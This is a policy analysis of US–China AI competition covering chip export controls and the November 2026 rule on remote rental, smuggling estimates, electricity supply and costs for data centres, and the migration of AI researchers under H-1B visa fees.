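The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters could apply for licences, but officials denied them by default for the most powerful chips, as C4ADS notes. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that computed about as fast as the restricted ones but exchanged data with each other more slowly. A year later BIS extended the controls to those chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

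Nvidia then designed the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that it is about a sixth as powerful as the H200. Its fast memory still makes it good at inference. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rules to more foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, but Nvidia could still sell the H20.

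In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which in practice banned those sales. It allowed them again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume.

In December 2025 Trump offered China the much stronger H200. BIS turned the offer into a rule on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would no longer presume that they should refuse a licence, and would judge each application by itself if it met certain conditions:

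- The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the measure of speed in American export rules, roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.
- The exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
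- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The limit on volume is generous. If American customers had taken a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, after an older Nvidia chip that calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory. So 500,000 H200s would give China more than twice the computing power of all the H20s it had imported, which Epoch AI estimates at about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

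China has hardly used the offer. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". Beijing requires companies to get permission to buy the H200, which fits his explanation. But Chinese companies could also use better chips than the H200 by renting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad.

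### Why renting was legal

In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, which it confirmed in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American controls therefore let data centres serve customers in countries where sending the chips would have required a licence. For example, a Chinese company could rent thousands of Blackwell chips in Malaysia even though it couldn't buy them.

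The House acted first, passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented compute, but industry groups and foreign governments objected to such a broad power over an international service (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The administration was also working on its own rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* suggested that officials might share it with industry as early as September.

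Nvidia's Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

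Officials were already preparing the rule when Huang resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted it, though it may have sped up its release. Trump's remark matters more for policy because it suggests that enforcement can depend on the current state of relations with Beijing. The dispute also seems to have changed who was in charge. BIS issued the new rule on 16 November, and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

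### The rule of November 2026

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. It restricts renting indirectly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the subsidiary is registered.

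*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule applies worldwide and to later changes of use. A Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve local banks therefore needs a licence before it rents enough of them to a Chinese company. A seller can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips or about 330 B200s, which are from the Blackwell generation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying that by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

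This is a low limit for training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 older chips, each about a third as fast as an H200, so 760 H200s have roughly a tenth of that cluster's computing power. They would cost $19 million at $25,000 each, the price implied by one of the smuggling cases in Epoch AI's report. A start-up could rent that many without a licence, but a company trying to match the best American models would need far more.

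The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as those that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, together they supply 12.7 million, and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

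A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of a dozen unconnected sites. These would be little use for training a frontier model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. Inference is easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy of the finished model and serve different users. The rule should therefore hinder a Chinese sprint more than a long Chinese effort to spread AI through its economy. BIS intended this effect, since it says the rule is meant to make advanced models harder to train.

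Data centres that were already supplying more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "may face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. A company like ByteDance, which runs recommendation systems and also builds AI models, could claim the exemption for chips it uses to build models, so an inspector would have to check what the chips were doing.

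BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip supplies. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

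John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new controls in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said the best American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent the chips there. These data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access, according to a study by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that Rogelberg cites. The study attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000, but even the low end is about 30 times the limit that applies abroad. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business,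 in which ByteDance still has a 19.9% stake, rather than ByteDance's AI laboratories. American agencies can also monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, which is one reason to prefer that Chinese companies rent in the United States.

The January rule's treatment of location is harder to defend. It lets a Chinese company apply to import H200s into China, where Washington can neither inspect them easily nor switch them off. If the same company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, officials presume that they should refuse. A government that wanted to keep some control over the chips would consider applications for Malaysia and presume refusal for China.

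### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the compute in the country and three times what China imported legally as H20s. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations said had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the number of dealers inside China and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. If both methods work, they should give similar answers, because a smuggler has to obtain a chip before anyone can resell it.

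The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on thin evidence. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions. In one, the Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that all the missing chips reached China.

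The estimated total also depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators catch. Epoch AI's best guess is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Known allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Before any discount for false allegations, that implies a total of about 375,000 if investigators caught 80% of the trade, or about three million if they caught 10%.

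Export controls make smuggling profitable, and smuggling can weaken the controls. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in China during the three months of the H20 ban. Dealers can charge up to twice the original price, and selling the chips is legal inside China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls (CNAS, 2025).

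The controls can still be useful despite smuggling. A company that pays double for smuggled chips gets half as many for its money, and has no supplier to call when they break. A large training cluster is also harder to assemble from many small illicit deliveries than from one order. But anyone who argues for denial should count smuggled chips when estimating China's compute, and expect dealers to adapt to the new licences for South-East Asia. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the study on remote access, told Rogelberg that smugglers would probably shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

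### Shortages and Chinese substitutes

Chinese developers have themselves complained about the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, and had never been money. He might have exaggerated to win government support, but Chinese companies have also paid smugglers' prices and rented chips across South-East Asia, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply what they needed.

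By CNAS's count, only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. The count predates Huawei's most recent growth, and Chinese companies have reason to hide their use of smuggled chips, so it may be off in either direction. It still suggests that Chinese chips had replaced Nvidia's in much of the market, but not for the most demanding work.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), most of it from domestic companies and from renting abroad. If renting is such a large part, the November rule could matter more than the long argument over the H20 and H200. But Rogelberg reports that in early December, after the rule came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres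 between 2026 and 2029.

Opponents of export controls say the controls created Huawei's AI chip business, and there is some truth in this. Beijing had wanted China to make its own chips for years before 2022, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's, and a chip maker without customers struggles to improve. American controls gave Huawei customers, and so did Beijing when it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20. Selling more American chips might not undo the effect, because the Chinese government can keep a market for Huawei whether or not Washington allows sales.

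Huawei needs machines as well as customers to produce chips, however, and separate controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China. As long as those controls hold, Huawei can't fill the orders it gains from a ban on Nvidia's chips. If they fail, the ban protects Huawei from competition just as it becomes able to supply the Chinese market. Anyone who favours denying China chips should therefore care even more about denying it the machines. One of the bills before the Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplying Chinese chipmakers.

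### Signs that a policy is failing

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is a poor test of chip policy because too many other things affect it. China has stayed within months of the American frontier with far less computing power. Critics of the controls take this as proof that they don't work, while defenders reply that China would otherwise have caught up. Some other measures better reflect what each policy is meant to do.

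| Policy | Signs of failure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deny advanced chips | Chinese laboratories train leading models on Chinese chips, or get enough American ones through smuggling and renting | Few models known to use Chinese chips; smuggling perhaps a third of compute in China |
| Sell older chips | China declines to buy, or buys many while its own chips improve just as fast | Few orders for the H200 |
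| Sell freely | American laboratories wait for chips while Chinese ones train comparable models | Not tried since 2022 |
| Control renting | Chinese companies rent as much as before through fronts, exempt uses or American sites | Existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get licences |
| Let China overinvest | Chinese data centres stay busy and their owners earn a return | Chinese companies still seeking more chips |

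The sales policy has come closest to failing at its own goal, because China can't become dependent on chips it doesn't buy. But the policy hasn't had an entirely fair test, because Chinese companies could rent better chips. If the November rule works, they will lose much of that alternative in early 2027. A rise in H200 orders would then suggest that they still want American chips and that Beijing is willing to let them buy some. If orders stay near zero even when companies can't rent, Beijing has probably decided to accept a shortage now to build its own industry, and offering a better chip probably wouldn't change its mind.

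## Supplying electricity to data centres

American companies can buy chips that Chinese companies can't, but they often have to wait for the electricity to run them. American generation was relatively flat from 2010 to 2020, according to the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office. Utilities and equipment makers therefore had little reason to prepare for fast growth. In January 2026, EIA (2026) forecast the strongest four years of growth in electricity demand since 2000, mostly because of large computing centres.

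### Why the chips have to wait

A data centre needs a connection to the grid, enough power stations to supply it, and equipment such as transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power. Each takes time to arrange, and the chips cannot start running until all three are in place.

Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator studies whether the extra demand would overload its lines. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, including northern Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centres. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM has proposed a single review for large customers and new power stations, which alone would take a year.

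If the existing transmission lines can't carry enough power, more have to be built. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the American and Canadian grids, counted nearly 900 transmission projects under construction or planned for the next ten years in its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), and found that at least 390 were behind their original schedules. Problems with sites and permits are among the most common causes, and late equipment deliveries also contribute. Developers of new power stations have to apply for grid connections too, and large gas plants need turbines that only a few companies make.

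### A one-gigawatt campus

A campus that draws one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A reasonable guess is that each chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network, cooling and electrical losses. At that rate the campus could run 500,000 chips, and at 1.5 kilowatts each it could run about 670,000. Half a million Blackwell chips would have well over 100 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4.

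Reuters' *US Power Use to Beat Record Highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports the EIA's forecast that American households will buy 1,541 TWh of electricity in 2026. That is about 10,600 kilowatt-hours for each of roughly 145 million household customers, so the campus would use as much electricity as 820,000 homes.

The same campus shows why developers care more about speed than about the price of power. Even at $25,000 each, a price for the older H200, the chips would cost $12.5 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, a year of waiting would lose $2.5 billion of that value. A year's electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $700 million, so paying double for it would cost the company less than leaving the chips idle.

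### Whether China's electricity makes up for its chips

China's chips use more electricity for the same work, but some people argue that this hardly matters because China has so much electricity to spare. The American figures below come from the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) and *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China's National Energy Administration published the Chinese figures for use and capacity, which appear in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) and *The National Energy Administration releases national electricity statistics for January-March 2026* (2026). The Chinese forecast is from the China Electricity Council, the industry body, as reported in Zhitongcaijing's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026).

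| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2025 | 4,425 TWh generated | 10,368 TWh used |
| Expected growth in 2026 | About 115 TWh (2.6%) | About 520 to 620 TWh (5–6%) |
| Capacity added in a year | 53 GW in 2025; 86 GW planned for 2026 | About 530 GW in the year to March 2026 |
| Supply outlook | Shortfall risks in much of the country within ten years | Balanced overall, tight in some regions in summer |

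China is adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States did in 2025. Nearly 80% of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce much less electricity over a year than they would at full capacity. But Mysteel reports that thermal capacity, most of it coal, rose by 6% in the year to October 2025, to 1,510 GW. That increase of about 85 GW is more than the United States added from all sources.

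China's surplus of electricity is less certain than its construction of new capacity. China has 3,960 GW of capacity and used an average of about 1,180 GW in 2025, but not all of the difference is spare, because much of the capacity is solar panels, which produce nothing at night. Chinese plants ran for an average of 703 hours in the first quarter of 2026, 66 fewer than a year before, but a rising share of solar lowers that average even if no coal plant stands idle. The China Electricity Council forecasts that supply and demand will balance, with supply tight in some regions in summer.

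China still has plenty of electricity for AI. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the country's compute, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, was 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If all of them ran in China at two kilowatts each, they would use 49 TWh a year. That is less than half a per cent of the country's electricity consumption and about a tenth of its growth in 2025. The true figure could be two or three times as high if the chips are inefficient, but that would still be less than 1.5 per cent of consumption.

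Electricity can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them. Suppose a Chinese chip uses two kilowatts and does a third of the work of a Blackwell. To match the one-gigawatt American campus, a Chinese company would need 3 GW and 1.5 million chips. China could easily supply the extra 2 GW, but the chips would be much harder to get, because Huawei and Cambricon together plan to deliver only about 1.25 million in 2026. Webster relayed reports in 2025 that many of China's AI data centres were unused, which also suggests that a lack of power was not holding them back.

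This could change if China learns to make many more chips. Its companies could then plug them in quickly, while American companies waited for grid connections. Controls on chip-making machines therefore give the United States time to build up its electricity supply, and are worth less if it doesn't use that time.

### How short the United States is

Grid planners measure safety by the reserve margin, the capacity beyond the highest demand they expect. NERC expects PJM's margin to fall below its target from 2029, and finds that 13 of the 23 areas it studies in North America could run short of electricity within the next ten years. It forecasts that peak summer demand will grow by 224 GW over the decade, mostly because of data centres, up from the 132 GW of growth it forecast a year earlier.

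So far the electricity shortage is mostly a forecast. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC saw no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, though analysts warned of a shortage in later years. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC said in November that the winter supply outlook had also improved, even with demand rising in 21 of the 23 regions.

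In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, published by the consultancy Grid Strategies, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that NERC is too pessimistic because it undercounts power stations that will probably connect and electricity that regions can import from each other, and because data centres may need much less power than utilities forecast. They find that every region could meet its summer needs in 2030 in the best case, where all their corrections are right. But NERC itself says that PJM and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, have revised their forecasts because some large projects slowed down or never appeared.

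### What each position would build

Sprinters want huge campuses for training, with electricity from any source that is ready soon. Webster says they would also restrict competing uses such as cryptocurrency mining. The sources that are ready soon are mostly solar and batteries, so even sprinters with no interest in clean energy would have to use a lot of it. Solar and batteries make up 79% of the capacity planned for 2026, while gas accounts for only 6.3 GW, according to Enerdata.

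Running a one-gigawatt campus around the clock on solar power and batteries takes about 4 GW of panels, because panels produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year. It also takes 16 gigawatt-hours of storage, or 4 GW of four-hour batteries, to cover 16 hours of little or no sun. The 24 GW of batteries planned for 2026 could support six such campuses if they all lasted four hours and were used for nothing else. The campuses would still need gas or grid power during a run of cloudy days. Battery capacity is growing fast, though. EIA (2026) counted nearly 52 GW in the middle of 2026, and operators plan to add another 54 GW by the end of 2028.

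Another quick option is to keep old plants open, as the White House proposed in its 2025 Action Plan. Utility Dive's *Reliability* reports that the Energy Department has used emergency orders to stop coal plants from closing, and that it told a court such emergencies need not be imminent. But old plants break down, and the energy that coal plants were unavailable to supply rose by 39.8 TWh in 2025, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*. That is enough to run four and a half of the one-gigawatt campuses for a year.

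Developers can also avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on their own sites. Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis, where residents complained about pollution from its turbines. The developer has to install spare turbines in case some fail, and a plant with no grid connection has no other customer if the AI business does badly. These drawbacks hardly matter to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but for someone planning for 2040, a plant that can also serve the grid is a much better investment.

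The long-race position is to build solar and batteries now, and transmission lines and advanced reactors later. Webster does not expect many advanced reactors before the 2030s, so they are of little use in a sprint. New transmission lines would also take too long to help with a 2028 deadline, but they are the safest part of this advice because homes and factories could use them even if AI fell short of expectations.

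Sceptics worry that the United States will build power plants for customers who never arrive. The revised forecasts in Texas and Virginia's region give this worry some support, though a slow grid, as well as a lack of demand, can delay a project. Sceptics would advise waiting for firm contracts before approving new plants, but the United States would lose years if the demand turned out to be real.

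### Whether inference needs small sites

Webster expects inference, which matters most in a long race, to need smaller data centres closer to users. So far, companies have kept building very large ones. Meta planned its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, for about a gigawatt, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is about as large. Training was a major reason for both, so they don't establish whether Webster is right, but both sites can also be used for inference.

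The distance between data centres and their users matters less than Webster suggests. A signal in optical fibre can travel 4,000 kilometres and back in about 40 milliseconds. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer and an AI agent may work for hours, so the data centres that run them don't need to be near the user. A large site can also serve people in many time zones, which keeps its chips busy. Cars and robots do need instant responses, but Webster expects them to carry their own chips, so they need good batteries more than a nearby data centre.

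He also likes solar power for inference because people use AI most during working hours, when the sun is out. But chips cost far more than electricity, so their owners will want to run them at night too.

A better argument for small sites is that they may connect sooner. A grid that can't supply a gigawatt in one place may have 100 megawatts to spare in each of ten places. That would suit inference, which is easier than training to divide among unconnected sites. If grid delays get worse, companies may build the small sites Webster recommends, but for this reason rather than Webster's.

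### Federal attempts to speed up connections

On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department instructed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large customers (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). That December FERC told PJM, a grid operator, to adopt clear rules for data centres built next to power stations.

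On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones within 60 days. It asked them to speed up their studies, accommodate generators on customers' own sites, and keep costs from shifting to other customers. The orders did not change any rules by themselves (Foley, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). They also did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). Major operators, including PJM, filed their proposals on 16 November.

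States limit what Washington can do. PJM wanted to cut power during shortages to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

Voluntary cuts look more promising. FERC has approved a "non-firm" service for large customers in SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Such a service lets the operator reduce a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. A campus that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its computing time, far less than it would lose by waiting a year for a firm connection. Developers can pause training for an afternoon more easily than a service that customers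 are using, so sprinters in particular should want this arrangement.

### Who pays

Data centres pay for the electricity they use and generally for their own connections (Harder 2026, *Who pays for the AI power boom?*). But utilities can spread the cost of new power stations and a stronger grid among all their customers. Under longstanding federal rules, a large customer generally doesn't have to pay both its share of the existing grid and the full cost of new lines built to serve it.

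The EIA expects household electricity prices to average 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 16.5 cents in 2024. That adds about $180 a year to an average household's bill. Utilities also spend money on storm repairs and old equipment, so the rise doesn't show that data centres are to blame. Fuel probably didn't cause the latest increase, because power stations paid 9% less for gas in mid-2026, though utilities can be slow to pass on savings. Neuman (2026) reports in *AI data centers* that it is hard to determine how much households pay for data centres or gain from them.

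In principle, bills could fall. A hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $2 billion a year that sells 20 TWh a year has to recover 10 cents of those costs on each kilowatt-hour. The one-gigawatt campus would buy another 8.76 TWh. If serving it added $500 million a year to fixed costs, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour would fall to 8.7 cents, but if it added $1.2 billion, that figure would rise to 11.1 cents.

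Households may not get the saving even in the good case. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, complains that some utilities ask regulators to set prices using new costs but old, lower sales. In this example, the utility would divide $2.5 billion by 20 TWh and charge 12.5 cents per kWh. Sceptics fear that a utility will build everything for the campus and the developer will then cancel, in which case customers would also pay 12.5 cents.

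Regulators can prevent both outcomes by using up-to-date sales figures and making developers pay for what utilities build for them. More than half the states have adopted or considered protections for households, according to Harder, and candidates of both parties called for stronger ones before the November midterms. A bipartisan bill in Congress would make large data centres cover more of these costs even if they cancel.

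Sprinters might object that such rules would slow construction, but the cost is small compared with that of the chips. In the example, the $500 million a year for new equipment is a fifth of the value the chips lose each year. Local opposition could delay a campus for much longer than paying for the equipment would, and residents have less reason to object if they know they won't have to cover that cost.

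## Recruiting and keeping researchers

The three positions differ on whom to recruit and train. As Webster describes them, sprinters want immediate visas for elite AI researchers, while a long race calls for more technical education at home and steady recruitment from partner countries, above all India. Sceptics would rather teach the whole public to use AI and judge what it produces, partly because they worry about misinformation.

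Some of these plans would work much sooner than others. An experienced researcher with a visa can start within months. A doctoral student who arrives in 2027 will probably graduate after 2031, and a fourteen-year-old who gets better mathematics lessons today might finish a doctorate around 2040. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 can leave both out of their plans. Public training could help sooner, for example by teaching hospital managers to ask how a diagnostic tool performs outside its maker's own tests, but it won't produce researchers.

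### Where researchers train and work

Most claims about AI talent go back to the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. MacroPolo randomly picked 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up the careers of their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from, and repeated this for 2022. The figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), except for the 38%, which comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

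| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Authors at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Chinese-educated share of the authors at American institutions | 27% | 38% |

Multiplying the second and fourth rows gives the share of all authors who had a Chinese first degree and worked for an American institution, which was about 16% in both years. America's share did not fall, but China kept nearly all of the growth in its own graduates. The proportion of Chinese-educated authors at American institutions therefore fell from more than half in 2019 to about a third in 2022. Some of the growth in Chinese-educated authors may only reflect researchers in China sending more of their papers to NeurIPS.

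China's share is smaller among the very top researchers. In 2022, 28% of this group came from the United States and 26% from China, according to MIT Technology Review (2024).

These numbers suggest that the long-race advice would work slowly. In 2019 only 31% of the authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, and 11% had earned it in India. To replace the Chinese-educated authors, the United States would have needed almost twice as many American graduates at that level as it had, or about three and a half times as many Indian graduates. Recruiting in India is a good way to add researchers, but it would take many years to make up for the loss of researchers from China.

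### Who stays and who leaves

Sheehan and Zhuang checked where the 100 Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still in training. Similarly, CSET had earlier found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still in the country five years later.

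With only 100 people in the sample, the true rate could be from about 79% to 92%. The study also classifies employers by where they are headquartered, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office would count as having stayed. Still, the mass departure of established AI researchers that some people expected US-China tensions to cause had not happened as of 2025.

Even when most researchers stay, the loss of one can be serious. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. An easier visa might not have kept Yang, who could start a company in China with less competition for Chinese customers and talent.

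*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of DeepSeek's researchers by matching the names on the company's papers to records in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Zegart and Johnston's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, with career records for 271 of them. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been at an American institution at some point, and they were the most cited people in the group. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

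Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers and then fails to keep them. But their sample is people who write papers for a Chinese company, and those people are likely to live in China, so we can't use it to estimate how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. Estimating that requires starting with people in America and following them, as Carnegie's study did.

The matching also looks unreliable. The 2025 version links DeepSeek's authors to Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, which suggests that the software sometimes confused them with people of the same name. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, though he studied in Hangzhou and built a hedge fund there. Mistakes like these mostly add foreign experience that people never had, so the true share who never left China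 is probably higher than 53.5%.

The study's most useful result for policy is that DeepSeek could have hired most of its staff even if the United States had never admitted a Chinese student.

### Fewer newcomers

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The movement data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are net figures (arrivals minus departures), so a fall could reflect fewer arrivals or more departures. America's net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both 12-month averages.

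If these are monthly averages, as the chart suggests, the net gain fell from about 3,900 people a year to about 300. The United States still had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, but it has lost almost all the growth that came from immigration.

The data exclude talent in China, so they are of little use for studying the largest source of foreign researchers. They do cover India, which had the largest net loss in 2025, but that loss was only 16.9, down from a past level of more than 300. The report, as quoted by ThePrint, describes India as turning into a "net absorber of talent". A long-race strategy that counts on Indian researchers moving to America therefore has to reverse this trend first.

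### The $100,000 fee

Most foreign graduates who take jobs at American companies use the H-1B, a three-year work visa that an employer can usually extend once. New H-1Bs for companies are capped at 85,000 a year in total, but universities are exempt. The country has close to 600,000 H-1B workers, about two-thirds of them in computing, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trump creates $100K entry fee for H-1B visas*.

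On 19 September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought in from abroad. They had been paying about $2,000 to $5,000. The order did not cover renewals or, generally, students already in the United States (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). Officials could waive the fee in the national interest, but only in "extraordinarily rare" cases.

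Courts disagreed about whether Trump could impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it, finding that Congress had given the president broad authority over who enters the country. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorised and that officials had skipped the required public comment (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*). In July an appeals court refused to let the government keep charging the fee during the appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump still renewed the order in September for another year.

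A second fee could matter more for AI. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap. Students at American universities who take a first job with a company normally fall under the cap, so a start-up hiring a new Stanford computer science PhD would have to pay. The original order mostly exempted such hires. Universities would not pay the new fee, as Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) notes.

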